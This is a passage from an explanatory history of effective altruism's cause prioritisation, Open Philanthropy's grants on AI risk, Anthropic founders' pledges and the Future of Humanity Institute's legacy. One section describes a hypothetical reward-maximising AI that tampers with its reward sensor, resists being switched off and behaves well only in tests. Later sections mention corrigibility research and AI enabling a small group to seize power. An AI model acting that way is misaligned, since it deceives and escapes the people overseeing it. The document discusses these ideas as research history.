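The other case was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined how closely the conference resembled preparations for advanced AI, including how new the danger was. For the study, MIRI published interviews with the scientists Paul Berg, David Baltimore and George Church, and with GiveWell's Alexander Berger. Like the casebook of philanthropic successes, both of Grace's studies started from existing success stories, so they can correct those stories but can't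 show how often such efforts fail.

### Where one cause ends

80,000 Hours concedes that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone who favours a cause can therefore raise its score by narrowing it to its most promising part.

Redrawing a cause's boundary does not always change its score. If someone divides a cause into ten identical parts, each has a tenth of the importance and a tenth of the funding, so the good done per dollar stays the same. If the parts differ, choosing the best one raises the score for a legitimate reason. But counting the benefits of the whole cause and the spending on only one of ten identical parts would make that part look ten times better than it is. 80,000 Hours therefore tells assessors to use the same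 definition of the cause for importance and neglectedness.

Work that helps a cause indirectly is harder to count. Few institutes try to prevent ageing, but much ordinary biomedical research contributes to that goal. 80,000 Hours found it impractical to measure such indirect work, so it counts only money spent deliberately on the problem and lowers the tractability score to compensate. If a problem receives $10 million of direct work and $1 billion of equally useful indirect work, doubling the direct work raises the total by only about 1%. This method works if the assessor remembers to make the adjustment and knows roughly how much indirect work there is.

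Biosecurity shows how much a cause's neglectedness can depend on whether government spending is counted. GiveWell counted about $5 billion of US government funding in 2012 but knew of only one American foundation in the field, working at a low level. If philanthropists were spending $5 million, biosecurity would be about a thousand times more neglected by philanthropic spending than by total spending, a difference of six points on the 80,000 Hours scale. GiveWell argued that foundations have different incentives from governments and might influence how governments spend their much larger budgets. This is a plausible reason to treat the two kinds of funding separately, but it does not justify ignoring government spending.

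### Judgement behind the scores

Scores can also make a moral judgement look like a measurement. To compare unlike causes, 80,000 Hours treats a 1% reduction in extinction risk as equal to saving one billion healthy years of life each year. It says that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain and depend on the assessor's values. In Matheny's asteroid calculation, leaving out future people raised the cost of saving a year of life 40,000-fold. That would change a cause's score by about nine points, more than the full zero-to-eight range of the tractability score.

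GiveWell made some of these judgements before investigating anything. In 2012 it gave animal welfare a low priority because its staff were "primarily interested in humanitarian giving". Colin Rust, a reader, pointed out in a comment that GiveWell rejects such reasoning from donors who start with a passion for education. His objection is fair, since the three criteria can't determine whose welfare counts.

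Published scores at least let critics see the assumptions and substitute their own. 80,000 Hours doesn't simply follow the scores. Some imply that one problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another, which it doesn't believe, because a very high score may contain a mistake and work on other problems may prove useful in unexpected ways. The blog essay *Effective Altruism* observes that very few people try to solve the equation. Most use the criteria as a checklist, which avoids false precision but brings back the risk of counting an advantage twice.

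### When neglect is a warning

A cause may have little funding because the people who know it best have given up on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give too much weight to how neglected a cause is, with very little justification.

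80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only when others have overlooked a cause for bad reasons, and advises people to ask why markets, governments and other donors have not solved the problem. GiveWell argued that catastrophic risks are neglected because much of the benefit of reducing them goes to future generations, who can't hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread so thinly that no group has a strong reason to lobby for it. This explains why governments might neglect even a solvable problem, but it doesn't show that any particular risk is solvable.

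Cotton-Barratt's model shows how much a cause's neglect must lower the probability that it is solvable to outweigh the advantage of being less crowded. If a cause has a hundredth of the funding of its rival, and its neglect halves that probability, an extra dollar is still 50 times as likely to succeed there. If experts avoid it because the true probability is a thousand times lower, the dollar is ten times as likely to succeed in the crowded cause. Funding figures can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to ask the experts why they stayed away. 80,000 Hours reports that GiveWell often found causes that looked uncrowded from outside but much less promising on closer study.

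## What grant records show about the influence of this work

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that donors would do more good by withholding money from the Singularity Institute than by giving to it. By the end of 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he led, had recommended grants of $4.25 million to the institute, by then called MIRI. He published his reasons both times, so readers can compare them with the research of the previous decade.

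### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute's plan to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI far more capable than people but with goals that suit them. He made three main objections:

- Even if 100 leading experts had checked the proof that such an AI was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have specified the wrong values, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world, and nobody could run an experiment first.
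- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Nearly all software can work as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and that it would be much safer.
- The institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

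The first objection resembles what Ord and colleagues had said about particle colliders, that a safety argument may itself contain a mistake.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation because it published little, had no impressive endorsements, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He repeated his 2011 objection to donating on the basis of a tiny chance of success, and noted that the institute's leading figures shared it. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in print.

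In the same post, Karnofsky still called reducing existential risk fairly promising and suggested that committed donors save their money in a fund for later. He had already written in a GiveWell post of June 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides". After 2012, his views changed mainly on whether the institute's worries were sound and whether anyone could usefully spend money on them.

### How catastrophic risks became a priority

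The change was gradual. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Karnofsky mentioned AI only alongside nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology that could make wars, terrorism and accidents worse. He thought the odds of human extinction in the next hundred years or so were "quite low". In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks rather than existential ones.

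By June 2014 GiveWell had shortlisted biosecurity, geoengineering and AI. It gave man-made risks priority over natural ones partly because humanity has survived for so long. GiveWell reasoned that if people had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting 300,000 years (0.9³⁰). FHI researchers published a fuller version of this argument five years later. GiveWell also warned that observation selection effects might distort the result, a problem Bostrom had raised in 2002. GiveWell had found that most people who compared such risks had ties to effective altruism, so it probably picked up these ideas in conversation as well as from papers.

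A month later, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) accepted that most of the good his organisation did might come through its effects on future generations. He wrote that without this belief he would probably have favoured helping poor people in developing countries and taken far more interest in animal welfare. This is direct evidence that his view of the far future affected his choice of causes.

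He based that view mainly on the great improvement in living conditions over the past few centuries, to which earlier people had contributed, and not on Bostrom's numbers. He saw no obvious flaw in *Astronomical Waste* but gave it limited weight because it relied on speculation about a distant future. He also denied that anyone who values the far future must work on preventing catastrophes, so by his reasoning a donor could care about the far future and still buy malaria nets. He thought people who took solid opportunities to do something useful, such as developing the steam engine, had a better record of improving the future than people who acted on uncertain theories about it.

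GiveWell had hoped to commit $5 million to $30 million a year to new causes by the end of 2014. Instead, in early 2015, Open Philanthropy announced a longer list of priorities, with biosecurity first. Its reasons for choosing biosecurity were mostly conventional, such as the present danger from natural pandemics and the chance to influence government spending, so a foundation whose staff had never read Bostrom could have made the same choice. AI is a better test of influence because few established experts were asking anyone to fund work on its risks.

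### Why Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

Karnofsky explained why he had changed his mind in Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored the Singularity Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments. He guessed that one of these counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in machine learning whose colleagues seemed uninterested in the institute's questions but did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing them.

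Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw none from AI researchers that used his tool argument. In early 2015 two people attended a conference on AI risk on Open Philanthropy's behalf, and their reports helped convince him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

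The book therefore influenced him largely through other people's reactions to it. He had known the basic argument since 2007, and in 2014 he learned that informed people could hear a careful version of it without refuting it.

He also cited two developments in AI that weakened his 2012 objection. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect. With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, agents might be easier to build than tools. MIRI had also become better organised, and he had learned that staff at MIRI and FHI seldom relied on extremely small probabilities. They expected to defend estimates of at least 1% or 10% for their main scenarios.

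*Astronomical Waste* appears in this account mostly as a reason for his earlier doubts. He had thought it typical of the group's habit of drawing extraordinary conclusions from simple logic, without deep investigation. By 2016 he was more willing to take such arguments seriously, partly because he had been reading about Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham had used similarly simple reasoning to support equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, long before most people agreed.

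### The 2016 case for funding work on AI risk

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He worried about people misusing it and about accidents in which a powerful system pursued the wrong goal.

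To show that useful technical work was possible, he described a system that learns to maximise a reward signal. If it were capable enough, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and resist being switched off. It might also behave well in tests, because it would discover this strategy only once it knew enough about the world. Researchers could already look for ways to design systems that would not behave like this.

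He found the cause neglected because only a few organisations worked on such dangers, most of them connected to effective altruism. He cited FHI and *Superintelligence* as an example of work on strategy. Elon Musk was the only other large private funder he knew of, and Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, since the technology might be more than a century away. He also feared that publicity about the risks could lead to hasty regulation.

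Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for their views, focusing on likely sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met less opposition than expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber" with his technical advisers and the effective altruism community.

### The early grants

Open Philanthropy got its money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it helped fund a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, though most of the programme's money came from Musk's $10 million gift. A panel of experts chose the recipients, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first round.

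In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), it did so "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research and decided against a larger grant. It then recommended $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates this to October 2017 in its own *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

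These were small sums for the funder. At a research event in June 2017, an Open Philanthropy speaker said it had recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, not counting those to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017). MIRI's 2016 grant was less than 0.5% of this. Karnofsky had said the "bet" on AI would consist mainly of senior staff's time, so the early grant totals understate how seriously Open Philanthropy took the subject.

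In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a larger grant of £1,620,452 to FHI, of which £1 million would raise the institute's unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to a little over a year's spending. Open Philanthropy named *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output. It also worried that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose research other grants already covered, so extra money might achieve less than FHI's record suggested. FHI listed macrostrategy among the four research themes the grant would support, and described it as finding the "crucial considerations" for humanity's future, which was Bostrom's term.

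The largest award came in 2018, when Open Philanthropy offered FHI up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. It committed $12,250,810 of this, roughly 70%, and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, as saying that FHI had made "major contributions" to the study of AI risk and humanity's long-term future.

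FHI never spent a large part of that money. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little capacity to process appointments and froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and an FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford" equal to that number of emails. The £13.3 million figure is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to support, but it overstates how much research resulted.

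### Other explanations for the grants

FHI's income rose substantially after *Superintelligence* was published, and the funder mentioned the book when explaining its decisions. This is consistent with the research having influenced funding, but it doesn't prove that the book caused the grants.

Karnofsky was interested in AI well before 2014, partly because of the same network. In 2007 Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who was then connected with the Singularity Institute, had pointed him to Bostrom's argument. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Moskovitz and Tuna came to GiveWell in 2011 looking for guidance on how to give. This is their advisers' account, but if it is right, the advisers' opinions probably mattered more than any enthusiasm Moskovitz and Tuna already had. Musk's gift came soon after the book and the conference, but the grant records don't show what persuaded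 him.

The influence of ideas is harder to separate from that of personal ties. Beckstead worked at FHI while investigating risks for GiveWell as a contractor, and Open Philanthropy announced in 2014 that he would join its staff full time that December. He shared a house with Karnofsky and later investigated both of the large grants to FHI. In his Open Philanthropy account, Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. He may be right, but he had no way to measure it. Living with Beckstead could have made him too generous to FHI, but it could also have helped him understand good arguments better.

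Progress in AI might have led Karnofsky to the subject without any of this research, but it does not explain why he ranked misuse and accidents above unemployment from automation. He thought unemployment would probably come gradually and was less likely to cause a global catastrophe, which closely follows the reasoning in the literature on existential risk. Other wealthy foundations could also see what deep learning was achieving, yet in 2016 he knew of no large private funder of this work except Musk. If technical progress had been enough, more of them should have started funding it at the same time.

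This work therefore probably influenced the choice of AI risk as a cause, but nobody can say how much of the money would have gone to AI risk anyway.

### Splitting money between worldviews

A donor who fully accepted Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* would have spent everything on existential risk, but Open Philanthropy did not. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) describes the organisation's policy of putting significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as total utilitarianism combined with Bostrom's argument.

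He illustrated the problem by comparing malaria nets with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated that $100 for nets would save one year of life, while the campaigns could spare 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each. The campaigns should then seem 10,000 times as good as the nets to someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's, and worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter. A funder that followed its best guess would put all its money into one or the other.

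His main reply was that causes run out of good opportunities. He guessed that in areas such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending that sum on each of the ten achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while spending the whole budget on the best achieves only 2 × 5 = 10.

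The argument works only if the worldviews are fairly close in expected value, as Karnofsky conceded. If the best one does k units, splitting gives k + 9 and concentrating gives 2k, so concentrating gives more once k is above 9. A 10,000-fold advantage would easily defeat the argument, as would Bostrom's figures. Karnofsky thought the expected values were similar once he allowed for doubts about the whole method of calculation, a caution he had called cluster thinking in 2014.

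His second argument concerned people whose values differ in ways that no evidence could reconcile. Such people might agree, before knowing which of them will be rich, that whoever has most of the money must share it among everyone's causes. The rich person would then do half as much good by their own standards, because the nine-tenths of the money they gave up would only have doubled it. Everyone else would gain far more. This resembles the bargaining between moral theories that Bostrom and Ord had proposed. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) developed the idea into separate "buckets" of capital for different worldviews.

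Working in several fields also let Open Philanthropy build expertise it could use if its opinions changed. The policy makes influence harder to infer from grants, because AI risk could receive tens of millions of dollars if staff found the case for it plausible, even if they did not think it was stronger than the case for malaria nets or hens. Open Philanthropy spent part of its budget on AI risk because of Bostrom's argument, but it did not follow his conclusion that existential risk should come before everything else.

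### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He had argued in his thesis that the far future matters overwhelmingly, so this is one of the most direct links between the research and the money. The fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism and had promised to give away much of his fortune.

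FTX collapsed that year, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that non-profits had been counting on grants the fund had promised, and that some had to return money they had already received. A Future Fund announcement is therefore evidence of what its staff wanted to support, but not that the recipient received the money or kept it.

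### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew much larger over the same years. It reports that it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and over $4 billion by mid-2025. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had begun to advise several major donors and no longer worked mainly for one foundation.

Its history does not break these totals down by cause. They cover farm animals, scientific research, aid policy and pandemics as well as AI, so the $4 billion does not measure the influence of far-future research. A list from Open Philanthropy includes five grants to FHI totalling about $19.9 million, or roughly 0.5% of the $4 billion. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell announced almost 14 times as much as those five grants for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

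FHI's share leaves out most of the money for AI safety and biosecurity, which went to other organisations. But the grants for bed nets show that Coefficient Giving still funds the kind of charity GiveWell started with. It has also raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and well-being in the past few years, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

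### Anthropic's pledges

A much larger sum may come from the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a *Forbes* estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company.

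Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026), a Swedish news report published soon after the listing, describes two further sources of funding. Anthropic is to give a new public benefit fund shares equal to 5% of the company, and more if the company's value passes certain levels. According to the *Financial Times*, more than 60 current and former employees have also promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. The report cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that all the commitments could eventually total about $156 billion.

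That estimate depends heavily on the share price, which fell below the offer price within a week of the listing. If the founders still own 1.8% each, 80% of their holdings is about 10% of the company. With the fund's 5%, the total is about $150 billion for every $1 trillion of market value, before counting gifts from other staff. This is only a rough check, because new share issues will have reduced the founders' percentages. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary.

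The sums in these records therefore have very different standing:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute to FHI researchers, 2015 | $1.8 million | Granted |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2016 and 2017 | $4.25 million | Recommended and granted |
| Open Philanthropy to FHI, five grants | $19.9 million | Committed, but FHI left a large part of the 2018 award unspent |
| Coefficient Giving to all causes, up to mid-2025 | Over $4 billion | Directed to grants |
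| Anthropic's founders | $37.8 billion at the March 2026 valuation | Promised |
| All Anthropic-related commitments | About $156 billion | An estimate of future value |

Several people at Anthropic have long-standing links to the effective altruism network. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, worked out the formula that Karnofsky used in 2011 to adjust unreliable estimates, and he has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, and the founders have not said they will follow its priorities.

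Some of the money may go to organisations that judge Anthropic's own conduct. The company's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review developers' claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that employees could become a major source of donations for such non-profits. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would favour charities that suit the industry's interests.

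The promises may already be changing how other people give. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who had blogged about names for the movement in 2012, considered what a public listing would mean for ordinary donors. He reasoned that if charities he cared about were going to receive far more money the following year, his own dollars would do more good now, and he expected to plan his donations accordingly.

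## The research fields and institutes that followed

By 2015 several questions that had occupied a handful of people at FHI and the Singularity Institute were becoming research fields, with their own conferences, agendas and specialists. FHI's own staff wrote much of the history of these fields, so claims of influence need more care than the publications and job moves, which readers can check. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only group involved early on and that outside associates did much of the work.

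### AI safety before *Superintelligence*

The Singularity Institute was working on AI five years before FHI opened. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, which ran to more than 270 pages. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who joined FHI ten years later, was among those who praised the work.

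Pueyo (2018), an ecologist and an outsider to the field, also traces the debate to Yudkowsky. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* credits him with the framing that later writers adopted, in which the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on its goals. Pueyo thought this made a political problem look like a technical one. Bostrom was also interested in the subject early on, and in 1997 he predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. But Yudkowsky was years ahead of FHI in treating the machine's goals as a research problem.

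### From a chapter to a field

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI needed far more space than he had planned, and it grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). An FHI study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical work on AI safety.

FHI researchers also published two ideas that became standard in the field. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would still tend to seek the same means, such as gaining more resources and avoiding being switched off. Sandberg says that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way among people worried about AI, which seems to divide the credit fairly between FHI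 and Yudkowsky's circle.

FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company, gave a talk, and FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees. FHI also conducted its 2011 survey on machine intelligence there, so some respondents may have read Bostrom's arguments before giving their estimates. FHI hosted more AI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 and September 2013. Stuart Russell gave the main address at the 2013 conference, so he knew the group before the book came out, and his later support was not simply a response to the book.

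In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. It excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The meeting led to a list of research priorities and an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 people had signed by 11 January, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter called for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, a goal that researchers could support even if they didn't expect superintelligence soon.

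In 2015 Armstrong wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and two others on "corrigibility", which means that an AI system does not resist correction by people. The next year he and Laurent Orseau of Google published a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

FHI researchers also pursued their interests at other organisations. Ough reports that Jan Leike, after working at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. Every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. His career links FHI to the AI companies, but they would have needed a similar method to build helpful chatbots anyway.

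Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give an idea of the field's size. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to find the relevant ones. They classed 2,874 papers (2.8% of the total) as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics (including bias and accountability), and only 609 as a mix of the two.

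Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but their data can't confirm this because they studied who wrote papers together, not whose ideas the papers used. Their safety category also includes topics such as keeping systems reliable when conditions change, which engineers had practical reasons to study whether or not they had read Bostrom.

### AI governance

A good safety method doesn't help if developers are too rushed to use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI projects in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) and showed that teams may put speed before caution when the winner takes everything.

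In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start its Governance of AI Program, and he published a research agenda the following year. Members of the programme and their collaborators wrote about several practical questions:

- A 2018 report, based on a workshop FHI had held the year before, examined how criminals and governments might misuse AI.
- Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI capabilities and challenged common beliefs about its competition with the United States.
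- Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to share the benefits of advanced AI widely.
- Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, an early proposal for international control of nuclear weapons.

The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the administrative restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. No other institution descends more clearly from FHI, because the same programme continued under almost the same name.

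Another line of AI research, on automation and jobs, left FHI much earlier. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in a related Oxford programme that began in 2011, estimated that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, a figure Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. A separate Oxford programme on employment took over that work, while FHI concentrated on catastrophe.

### Biosecurity

Bostrom's 2011 classification of information hazards covered every kind of knowledge. In 2019 Gregory Lewis and four co-authors, including Sandberg, applied the idea to biotechnology, where the same finding can help both doctors and attackers. Members of FHI's biosecurity team also studied how investigators might trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, and Lewis helped compile a record of dangerous laboratory accidents and escapes from 1975 to 2016. FHI sent people to the Biological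 Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva in December 2017.

In early 2020 the team warned colleagues about the new coronavirus and advised them to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials in several governments. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to make longer-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered to fund this work, but according to Ough, the university's rules made the grant too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

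Jan Brauner and colleagues also published an influential paper in *Science* on which government measures had slowed the virus. This was useful epidemiology, but it did not depend on any theory of existential risk. The 2019 paper on biotechnology is better evidence that Bostrom's concepts shaped later research. Ough writes that FHI helped shape governments' biosecurity policies, though he doesn't name a specific policy.

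### Global priorities research

FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism started the Global Priorities Project in 2014 to try to bring cause prioritisation into public policy. That year Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk for the annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. In 2017 the project published a report on diplomacy and existential risk, after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry.

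The Global Priorities Institute opened in Oxford in 2018 with a more academic aim. Its founders wanted philosophers and economists to study how to do the most good, and the institute later added psychology. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits Hilary Greaves, the first director, with building a community of researchers around these questions. The institute's *History of GPI* lists 20 workshops, five books and well over 100 papers by its staff and associates.

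The list includes some of the best criticism of the earlier work, such as David Thorstad's objections to the calculations about extinction risk and Teruji Thomas's case against the anthropic shadow. Such criticism is a sign that the subject had matured, because researchers could now build a career on showing where its founders had been wrong.

Ough had pointed to the institute as a comparable body that survived in the Faculty of Philosophy, partly because other academics could more easily recognise its work, but it closed at the end of July 2025. Its published history gives no reason for the closure.

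### *The Precipice* and governments

Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, about two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. It explained the risks from climate change, AI and engineered pandemics to general readers. In 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

Sandberg lists further contacts with governments. Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations, and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. FHI staff helped write *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. The Paymaster General, a government minister, praised it in a speech. Several junior researchers went to work in government for a time.

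Officials clearly listened to these researchers, but Sandberg does not identify a law or budget that their work changed. Sandberg also acknowledges that the pandemic had made officials more interested in global risks. The pandemic can't explain all of that interest, because the chief scientific adviser had already published Beckstead and Ord's chapter in 2014 and Bostrom had briefed a UN committee in 2015.

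### How FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

The university has said little about the closure. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly reviews how it organises research, and recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* notes that the faculty never published its reasons for the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that the university had attributed the closure to a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

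Former staff have described what the faculty may have objected to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card and left the faculty with the bill. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world.

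Relations worsened when FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. He wrote to Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research before the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back about a year. Sandberg agrees that FHI invested too little in university politics.

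In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and written out a racial slur. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university denied any link between the email and the closure. The email did not start the conflict, since the freeze began more than two years before it became public. But it may have made FHI harder to save. Senior staff had considered moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, or leaving the university, but none of these plans worked.

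Most of this evidence comes from FHI's side, since the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough. It suggests a quarrel over administration and academic culture, and gives little reason to think Oxford had judged FHI's conclusions wrong.

### Macrostrategy in 2026

Forethought, a non-profit based in Oxford but independent of the university, now does much of what people call macrostrategy. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024. Forethought said in its launch announcement that it would stay small, and named FHI as a model. Its *About us* page listed 13 people in October 2026.

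Its research is mostly about what happens if AI starts to do the work of scientists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a century of technological progress could then take only a few years. The other papers in Forethought's *Our research* cover a wide range of questions:

- Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people seize power, because a coup would no longer need human soldiers and officials. They recommend testing AI systems for secret loyalties.
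- Avi Parrack asks whether the United States could slow AI development while competing with China. He thinks it probably could, since it has about nine times as much computing power for AI.
- Jordan Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider whether the first country or company to expand into space could shut out the rest. They give a 5% chance that it would gain a decisive advantage.

Some of these papers develop much older ideas. In 2002 Bostrom counted a permanent world dictatorship as an existential disaster, and the work on coups examines one way it could begin. Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up AI tools that help people reason and cooperate, which applies differential technological development within AI. The probabilities in these papers are still personal judgements, as they were in FHI's surveys.

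Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its research has influenced AI companies' plans and 80,000 Hours' list of top problems. This is a fundraising claim, and the page doesn't name the companies. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its list is not an independent endorsement.

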